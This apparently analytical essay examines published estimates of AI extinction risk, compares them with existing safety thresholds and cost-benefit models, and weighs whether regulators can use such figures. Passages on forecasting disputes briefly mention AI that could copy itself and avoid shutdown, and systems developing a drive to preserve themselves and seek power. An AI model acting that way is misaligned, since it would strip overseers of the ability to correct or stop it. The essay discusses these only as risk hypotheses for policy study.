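Officials' answers to the proposed poll would probably imply a different threshold for each measure, which a single question about "acceptable" risk would not reveal. Suppose that at a 1 percent chance of extinction, 80 percent of officials would support compulsory safety tests but only 10 percent would halt development, and that at a 25 percent chance, 95 percent would support tests and 70 percent would support a halt. Most officials would then have a threshold of 1 percent or lower for testing and between 1 and 25 percent for a halt.

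A poll asking officials what they would do at different probabilities of an AI catastrophe would work best if each official saw one probability, chosen at random. Officials who see the whole list may feel obliged to demand tougher measures at each higher probability, and may take the middle of the list as a hint about what is reasonable. Even with random assignment, the poll would measure what officials think they would do if they believed the number, whereas in practice they would first ask who had calculated it.

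### Local officials became keener on regulation without a number

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports two surveys of local elected officials in the United States, with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the surveys, and the share with a negative view of AI's effects up to 2100 rose from 35 to 55 percent. About half of the officials felt inadequately informed about the subject.

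The surveys didn't ask about the probability of a catastrophe or an acceptable level of risk. ChatGPT came out during the period they cover, and AI became a national political issue in 2023. The local officials' main worries included inequality, lost jobs and data security. These familiar concerns and the sudden public attention seem to have been enough to increase support for regulation by 18 percentage points, although the surveys can't prove the cause. Supporting regulation in a survey is much easier than voting for a particular rule that local businesses oppose.

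### What experts want from a risk threshold

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked AI policy specialists more detailed questions about how thresholds should work. Of the 379 experts invited in autumn 2024, 166 responded, and about a quarter of those worked in the public sector. They rated 98 statements, none of which proposed a numerical limit, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

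On average, the experts favoured a system very like Britain's, with an upper limit (1.25), a broadly acceptable level (0.91) and, between the two, the "grossly disproportionate" test for safeguards (0.90).

But the experts were neutral on average (0.00) about whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically prevent a company from releasing a system, which could reflect general indifference or an even split between supporters and opponents. Schuett and colleagues attribute this result mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates. The experts strongly preferred that a company examine the system further before releasing it (1.49).

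They were much firmer about dangerous abilities. They agreed that a company should pause development and deployment if its system crossed a "red line", meaning it had an ability that no safeguard could make acceptable (1.27). The national security practitioners in IST's survey also agreed more about prohibited uses than about an acceptable probability. Both groups seem more willing to forbid something they can recognise than to enforce a limit on something they can only estimate.

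The experts gave almost equal, moderate support to three ways of choosing the number: expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral (−0.02) about Starr's method of inferring an acceptable risk from the dangers people already live with. They also doubted whether other industries' limits could apply to AI (0.82), so those who supported using them may have meant only as a starting point.

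The experts didn't want AI companies to set the threshold alone (−1.43), and they suspected that companies would play down risks to stay below it (1.44). They preferred panels that included governments, companies, academics and the people affected (1.08).

The survey may have made thresholds look more popular than they are. It had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and some participants volunteered that they doubted it.

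### Public opinion

There doesn't seem to be a published poll on how large a risk of AI catastrophe the public would accept. Polls usually measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, or how much they worry about it. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI as a top issue.

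So more than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction cared more about at least two other issues. A politician who looked only at the 27 percent would greatly overestimate how many votes depend on AI. Some of these voters may have been thinking of the distant future, some may have doubted that any politician could prevent extinction, and some may have agreed with an alarming statement without much thought.

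Asking people what risk they would accept is harder, because the answer depends on what they get in return and who else bears the risk. Several researchers have proposed that the public, or panels of affected groups, should help set the acceptable level of risk for AI. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most developers still use capability thresholds instead of stating how much risk is acceptable.

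## What would existing limits require if published AI risk estimates were taken at face value?

If there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, each person's yearly risk of dying that way is about 1 in 95. That is roughly 100 times Britain's limit for the public and 20,000 times the US goal for prompt deaths near a nuclear plant. An extinction risk of about 0.7 percent by 2100 would reach the British limit, and most published estimates are well above that. Cost-benefit analysis supports very large spending on safety, but if AI also lengthened people's lives, the same analysis could justify a risk that no safety regulator would allow.

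### The published estimates

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked separate groups for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent both with no time limit and for the next 100 years, and 10 percent when the question specified that people had been unable to control the AI. The averages were between 14 and 19 percent because a minority gave very high figures. No later wave seems to have replaced this survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark for the audience at a Harvard event, whose median answer was between 40 and 60 percent.

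In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The figures for 2050 were 1 and 5 percent.

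The institute had earlier brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned experts gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.12 percent.

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and the organisers had invited people who work on such dangers.

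Some of the best-known estimates come from individuals. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Whitworth's interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI* gives estimates of 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 percent from Google's Sundar Pichai. These three estimates had no time limit, and Amodei was answering a question about catastrophic harm to humanity, which needn't mean extinction.

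### Each person's yearly risk

The table assumes the same risk every year, starting in 2026 for estimates that run to 2100. It also assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone, except in the two rows from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where it kills exactly 10 percent of people, the minimum that meets the definition. Amodei's figure appears twice because he gave no time period.

| Estimate | Yearly risk to each person | Multiple of the British public limit | Multiple of the US prompt-death goal |
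|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 62,000 | 0.16 | 32 |
| Expert panel, slow progress, 2% by 2100 | 1 in 37,000 | 0.27 | 55 |
| Expert panel, rapid progress, 10% by 2100 | 1 in 7,000 | 1.4 | 280 |
| AI researchers, 5% in 100 years | 1 in 1,900 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Concerned experts, 20% by 2100 | 1 in 330 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Summit attendees, 25% by 2100 | 1 in 260 | 39 | 7,800 |
| Amodei, 25%, if by 2100 | 1 in 260 | 39 | 7,800 |
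| Hubinger, 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | 105 | 21,000 |
| Amodei, 25%, if within ten years | 1 in 35 | 290 | 58,000 |

A hazard at the British limit carries about a 0.1 percent risk of death per decade. A p(doom) above that for the next ten years exceeds the limit if "doom" means that everyone dies. The US goal is far stricter and would allow about a 1 in 27,000 chance of extinction by 2100.

The sceptics' figure is about a sixth of the British limit, but it is 16 times the level that Britain's HSE considers broadly acceptable and above HSE's benchmark for new nuclear stations. So even if the sceptics are right, a developer under the British system would have to keep reducing the risk wherever it reasonably could.

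Some of these multiples are too high, because several of the estimates include disempowerment, which might kill nobody. Excluding outcomes without deaths could bring the researchers' median of 5 percent within the limit, but only if those outcomes made up more than 80 percent of the probability. Hubinger's figure would not change, because he was writing about AI killing everyone.

### A risk that passes one test and fails the other

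In the 2026 survey of national security practitioners, 40 percent put the chance of AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 5 percent or higher. A 5 percent chance over 24 years is about 1 in 470 a year. If exactly 10 million of the world's 8.2 billion people died, and everyone was equally likely to be among them, each person's yearly risk would be:

1/470 × 10 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 2.6 in a million

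This is nearly 40 times lower than the British limit for an individual. An official who looked only at individual risk would let the activity continue and ask for reasonable precautions.

HSE's societal guideline gives the opposite result. It is 1 in 5,000 a year for events that kill 50 or more people, which include a catastrophe that kills 10 million. At 1 in 470 a year, the risk from AI would be about ten times the guideline, even if only 50 of the deaths were counted. Extending HSE's line to 10 million deaths gives a limit of 1 in a billion a year, and the risk from AI would be about two million times that.

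HSE's guideline applies to a single site, while the estimate covers all AI worldwide. Britain has had about 1,400 major hazard sites, so it accepts a higher frequency for the whole country than for any one site. If ten AI companies contributed equally to the risk, each would be responsible for about 1 in 4,700 a year, which is close to the guideline for 50 deaths but about 200,000 times the extended line for 10 million.

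### Extending the lines to eight billion deaths

The same extension can go all the way to extinction. With eight billion deaths, the British and old Dutch lines give:

British: 0.01 / (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1 in a trillion a year

Dutch: 0.001 / (8 × 10⁹)² ≈ 1 in 10²³ a year

Hubinger's estimate is about eight billion times the British figure. But these numbers are very little help in deciding how much extinction risk a government should accept, because the answer depends almost entirely on the slope of the line, which officials chose with chemical works in mind. The two lines differ by a factor of 100 at ten deaths and by a factor of 80 billion at eight billion deaths.

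The natural risk of extinction from asteroids is roughly 1 in a billion a year, about 800 times the British figure. Nobody could show that an activity stayed within either limit, and the same is true of Kent's limits for particle colliders.

The US rule for rocket launches limits expected casualties to 0.0001 per launch, whatever the size of the accident, so it needs no such extension. If regulators applied the rule to the release of an AI model, the chance that the model would kill all 8 billion people could be no higher than 1 in 80 trillion. Engineers wrote the rule for debris falling on a few people, so it is no better a guide to extinction than the lines are.

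Even with this uncertainty, if a developer's product has a 1 percent chance a year of killing everyone, its risk exceeds both the British limit for one person and the British guideline for 50 deaths, which regulators have used in practice.

### Russell's ceiling

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has proposed limiting the risk of human extinction to between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. In his interview with Whitworth, he started with an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, which he put at 1 in 10 million a year, and said the chance of extinction would have to be lower. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

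Russell's starting point is much stricter than the US target for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, but his next step is very lenient because it treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill eight million times as many. Starting from the US target and reducing it in proportion to the deaths, as Kent did, gives a limit of about 1 in 80 billion a year. Russell's two departures from existing practice partly cancel out, which is why his result doesn't look unreasonable.

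His multiples correspond to a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, or about 10 percent over a century. By Hubinger's figure, AI would be one million to ten million times too dangerous.

Russell argued differently in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI head Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". This argument avoids the doubtful comparison with a meltdown, but it is a version of the asteroid test that Kent rejected. The asteroid risk is also nearer the stricter end of Russell's range.

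In the same testimony, Russell said it was very difficult to put a reliable percentage on extinction risk, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. A developer therefore couldn't prove that its system's risk was below 1 in 100 million, or even below 1 in 1,000. If the law put the burden of proof on developers, any ceiling in this range would act as a ban until someone could demonstrate safety. Russell would probably accept that, since he signed a 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until developers can build it safely. He has also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", according to NDTV, which would mean separate limits for extinction and for lesser disasters.

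### What reducing the risk is worth

For a simple cost-benefit analysis, suppose a programme would lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With 340 million Americans and a value of $10 million per life, the benefit to the United States is:

340 million × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

That is about 12 percent of a year's GDP, and it counts only the deaths of Americans alive today. The mathematician Timothy Gowers points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that the same reduction would save more than eight million expected lives worldwide.

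In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) make the general case that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify far more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Advocates of such spending often appeal to longtermism, the view that decisions now should give heavy weight to the interests of the vast number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in extinction risk. Democratic governments can't base policy on that argument, but they already use cost-benefit analysis for road safety and air pollution.

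Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the probability of death doesn't work for large risks, because that value is meant for very small ones. By this method, removing a 10 percent chance of extinction would be worth $1 million per person in the United States, or $340 trillion in total. That is about twelve times yearly GDP, more than the country could pay.

The economist Charles Jones deals with this by making people pay for safety out of what they would otherwise consume. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he derives a rule for the share of income, s, that a country should spend on reducing the risk:

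s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk and 180 times yearly consumption for the value of life, a country should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP, or roughly $500 billion a year in the United States.

Jones's full model gives larger amounts. In his main case, he assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic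 to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, close to what the researchers' median implies for one decade, the answer falls to 8.3 percent of GDP. For a 10 percent risk, the same equation gives about 40 percent of GDP a year, roughly the share the United States spent on its military at the height of the Second World War.

These results depend heavily on whether spending can reduce the risk, which nobody knows. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions and an initial risk of up to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

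The sceptics' estimate, which comes to about 0.016 percent per decade, would justify no spending in his main case. Some precautions may still be worthwhile, because they may work much better than he assumes. For example, a $1 billion testing programme that removed a tenth of the sceptics' risk would avoid about 5,400 expected American deaths, a benefit worth $54 billion.

Jones also assumes that companies will build advanced AI whatever happens, so the government can only pay to make it safer. But if the risk is 10 percent, building less of it may be a cheaper precaution. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that analysts expected more than $600 billion of capital spending on AI in the United States in 2026, about 2 percent of GDP. Halting all of that spending would cost far less up front than spending 40 percent of GDP on safety, though the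 country would lose whatever benefits the AI would have brought.

### Counting the benefits of AI

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), examines how much risk those benefits could justify. In its simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction for as long as people use it. Official values of life imply that an American values a year of life at about six years' worth of consumption. A 1 percent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as a 6 percent fall in consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so starting to use AI is worthwhile.

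At a yearly risk above about 1.7 percent, the loss exceeds the gain and people should never start. If Hubinger's figure is close to 10 percent, it works out to 1.05 percent a year, which is below that level. Amodei's 25 percent would be above that level if it applied to the next ten years.

People should also stop using the AI at some point, because life becomes more valuable as they get richer. How soon depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If extra income loses value faster, as most economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

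In a second model, the whole extinction risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Higher risk aversion means extra income loses its value faster.

| Benefit of AI | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% yearly growth, and death rates halved | 29.0% | 26.5% |

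Unlimited wealth does little to justify the risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption. Longer lives justify much more risk. If AI halved the ordinary death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years, so AI would save lives as well as risk them. Under the model, that benefit would justify taking the 25 percent risk that Amodei estimates.

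Other economists find much lower limits. In the main example of Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI raises growth to 30 percent a year but doesn't lengthen lives, and the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28 percent. The paper's text misprints this as 0.0028 percent. If only risk aversion changes, the limit rises to 45 percent when it is lowered from 1.5 to 1, and falls to about 0.001 percent when it is raised to 2. The main example is probably too strict, because its numbers imply that a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, which is a higher value than any government uses and far above the six years in Jones's work.

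Jones derives his high limits by treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although many people think extinction would be much worse. Growiec and Prettner note that humanity can recover from individual deaths through births, but not from extinction. They also warn that a few political leaders or company heads, who may be unusually willing to take risks, will probably make the decision for everyone.

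Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out the option of waiting, which may be its most important omission. If AI would halve a death rate of 1 percent a year, a ten-year delay would raise each person's chance of dying in the meantime by roughly five percentage points. Counting only deaths among people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if research during that time could cut the extinction risk by more than about five percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent and thinks ten years of research could halve it should therefore want to wait, even though Jones's model implies that building the AI at that 25 percent risk is better than never building it.

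### What each rule would order

The next table applies several existing rules and Jones's models to three of the estimates. The results are for a regulator that has the power to act, accepts the estimate and counts every catastrophe as killing everyone. For the aviation rule, extinction counts as a single catastrophic failure of a system that runs all year.

| Rule | 0.12% by 2100 | 5% in 100 years | More than 10% in ten years |
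|---|---|---|---|
| British limit for the public | Permission, with further reduction | Refusal | Refusal |
| Certification of airliners | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| US workplace law | Unclear; just below the "clearly significant" level | A new rule, if feasible | A new rule, if feasible |
| US air pollution law | A stricter limit | A stricter limit | A stricter limit |
| Asteroid warning protocol | Nothing | A formal notice | A notice and planning on the ground |
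| Jones's spending model, main case | No spending | 8.3% of GDP a year | About 40% of GDP a year |
| Jones's benefits model, faster growth only, risk aversion of 2 | Go ahead | Stop, narrowly | Stop |
| Jones's benefits model, death rates halved as well | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead, up to 29% |

The two licensing rules are the only ones that would stop a developer outright. The aviation rule is the strictest, with a limit of one in a billion per hour. Even the sceptics' estimate exceeds this, at nearly two in a billion per hour, and a 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1,200 times the limit.

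The US nuclear goals aren't in the table because a plant that misses them faces no automatic penalty. An AI system 20,000 times over the goal for prompt deaths would presumably fail the separate requirement of "adequate protection", but the regulator would have to make that judgement.

US agencies' record on carcinogens suggests that they would act even on the sceptics' estimate of AI risk. That estimate implies a lifetime risk of about 1 in 900 for each American and some 5,500 expected deaths a year, well above the level at which the agencies that Travis and colleagues studied always regulated. But those agencies had laws that covered the chemicals, and they had risk estimates that they were prepared to defend in court.

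## Why might a regulator be unable to use a p(doom) figure?

A regulator who relies on a risk estimate has to explain where it came from, and most p(doom) figures come from one person's judgement, with no data or model that others can check. The figures can also change by several orders of magnitude when researchers word the question differently. And they describe the risk from AI as a whole, while a regulator has to decide about a particular company, system or safeguard. Regulators can still use expert judgement, as US nuclear agencies have done for accidents and eruptions too rare to estimate from past records alone. But those agencies asked experts about specific parts of a well-defined problem, and AI risk modellers have only begun to do the same.

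### The missing basis

The fullest case against using p(doom) figures in policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, to act legitimately, a government that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons, and that a forecaster can supply reasons only from past cases, a theory, or a record of accurate forecasts. They do not object to forecasting AI risk as research.

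Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases because they have data on thousands of similar drivers. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't learn from these whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

Theory can be used to estimate the risk from asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them work out how often larger ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of calculations that assume a human-level system needs about as much computing as a brain. That assumption is much less reliable than the physics used for asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people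 would lose control of AI.

A forecaster's record shows almost nothing about how accurate they are on very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better, or a trillion under the Brier score. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would probably be enough, because luck would affect them equally wherever they agreed. That is still more than all the answers Friedman collected from officials.

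Short-term results haven't separated good judges of AI risk from bad ones either. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that if governments used any of these numbers, they should prefer the superforecasters'.

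By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6 percent. But specialists were too optimistic about green technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions in the specialists' fields. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. Accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so it offers no grounds for preferring either group's figure.

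Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may add to the bias. One common rule gives forecasters an infinite penalty if they assign zero probability to something that then happens, but almost no penalty for exaggerating a rare danger.

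Averaging can make a figure look high as well. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 20 percent or 1 in 10,000. The average is about 10 percent, even though the forecaster sees an even chance that the danger is tiny. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The average is still the right number for a cost-benefit calculation, but it doesn't show how far one good piece of evidence could move the estimate, which is why Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted analysts to report that separately.

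### Does uncertainty favour restraint?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander replied, in a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. Their essay recommends policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and Englander asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk were high.

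According to the essay, whoever wants to limit other people's freedom carries the burden of proof. Under a licensing law, the company carries it instead. The lack of a sound estimate is therefore a serious obstacle for an agency that wants to write a new prohibition, but much less of one for an agency that issues licences.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since avoided probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe what they see as the median outcome without giving numbers, and ask governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse. They restated this thesis in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

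The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the danger by controlling AI systems without first giving them the right goals. A regulator could learn more from this argument than from two competing percentages, because some of the claims are testable. For example, officials can measure how fast companies adopt a new system.

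### Answers that change with the wording

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 American college graduates alongside its tournament. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median 2 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to give their answer as "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

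The second answer, 1 in 30 million, is 600,000 times lower than the first, 2 percent. Spread evenly over the period, a 2 percent chance is a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,900, which is above Britain's limit for the public. A 1 in 30 million chance is about 1 in 2.3 billion a year, far below the level at which HSE asks for no further reduction. A regulator applying these thresholds would therefore ban AI or ignore it depending on how the same group of people was asked the question.

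It isn't clear how much of the drop came from the change to odds and how much from the examples, since most of the examples were very unlikely events. Percentages may push estimates up, because the ones we see in daily life, in weather forecasts or election polls, are mostly between 5 and 95.

The format probably affects specialists and superforecasters less, because they have usually thought about the subject before and are more used to probabilities, but the institute didn't run the comparison on them. Even a much smaller shift than the public's would matter. If experts' answers fell by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, their median of 3 percent would become 1 in 20,000 by 2100, or less than 1 in a million a year.

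Experts' answers depend partly on wording. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median chance of catastrophe doubled when the question specified that people had been unable to control the AI, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered each version, but the two groups were similar enough that the answers probably differed because the extra detail made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

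Officials and experts can also use the same number to mean different things. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A regulator could not meaningfully compare a figure used that way with a reactor's calculated accident frequency.

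Researchers could fix part of this problem by defining the event precisely, asking half the respondents for percentages and half for odds, and publishing both results. If the two differed by a factor of ten, a regulator would at least know how much the estimate depended on the form of the question.

### Why long discussions changed few minds

In the 2022 tournament, participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side moved the other much, which suggests that the disagreement did not come from missing information. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for decades. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme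 forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people from each side, over eight weeks. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The groups also agreed on the chance of AI that outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, which both put at about 90 percent.

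The two groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. They reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

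The two groups also differed over how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. A commenter on the results pointed out that this may not be a difference in temperament, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while someone who expects no break can point to the past.

Participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would seriously harm humanity over the next thousand years, which the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance and the sceptics 30 percent.

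Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar split among 111 AI specialists. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always turn off, while others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The least worried knew least about AI safety research, perhaps because reading its arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to read them. Of the whole sample, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like power and survival. Only a tenth of those invited took part. Lack of knowledge also can't explain the views of the sceptics in the institute's project, who spent a median of 80 hours on it.

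Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recognise that accuracy scores arrive too slowly to help with such questions, and propose adding measures based on how forecasters judge one another. One method rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Narayanan and Kapoor object that, because there is so little evidence to find, the easiest way to win is to start from the last tournament's published median. Estimates might then converge without becoming more accurate.

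For some decisions, a regulator wouldn't need the experts to agree. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, and the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the high figure, is about 1.5 percent. Over the period to 2100, these are yearly risks of roughly 1 in 700 and 1 in 4,700, both above the British limit of 1 in 10,000. But if an agency had to defend its choice of average in court, no evidence in the dispute could settle which one was right.

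### One number for all of AI

Even an agreed figure might not help, because it doesn't identify what a regulator should regulate. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard way of breaking down risk:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

For a flood, the hazard is the chance that water comes over the dyke, the exposure is the value of the houses behind it, and the vulnerability is how badly water damages them. Benthall complains that people name the hazard in AI risk only as "AI", which is too vague for a claim about the end of humanity. A p(doom) of 10 percent might come mostly from one careless developer, from criminals using free models, or from a system that nobody has designed yet, and an agency would need a different rule for each.

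How much a rule would reduce the danger also matters. Suppose one official puts p(doom) at 20 percent but thinks compulsory testing would lower it only to 19.9 percent. Another puts it at 2 percent and thinks testing would lower it to 1 percent. The second official has ten times as much reason to require the tests.

A related difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on AI as Normal Technology, is that AI risk has no obvious baseline. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody does anything, and officials can weigh the cost of a deflection mission against that risk. If nobody did anything in the case of AI, it wouldn't be built and there would be no risk. Forecasters could imagine companies making AI more capable without making it safer, but companies work on control as part of ordinary product development because customers want systems that do as they're told. An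 agency considering a rule can still use probabilities, because it needs to know only the risk with the rule and without it, not the risk with no precautions at all. The commenter therefore goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

Forecasters can give separate estimates for different circumstances, as the institute's 2026 panel did for slow and rapid AI progress. But the panel's figures don't show that a law to slow AI down would cut the risk from 10 percent to 2 percent. Progress might be slow because the technology turned out to be less powerful than people feared, which would make it safer in a way that a law could not.

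A regulator could still treat a total for the whole industry as a risk budget and divide it among the ways a catastrophe could happen, as aviation regulators divided an accident rate among an airliner's possible failures. The regulator would need at least a rough list of those ways.

### Yudkowsky's alternative

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of extinction from AI, considers the danger extremely high but wishes people would stop exchanging p(doom) figures. In a 2008 essay, *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, he advised against turning a judgement made without numbers into something that looks like a calculated probability. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. An answer such as "none" or "a worldwide halt" would reveal how a person thinks the danger works, which a percentage wouldn't.

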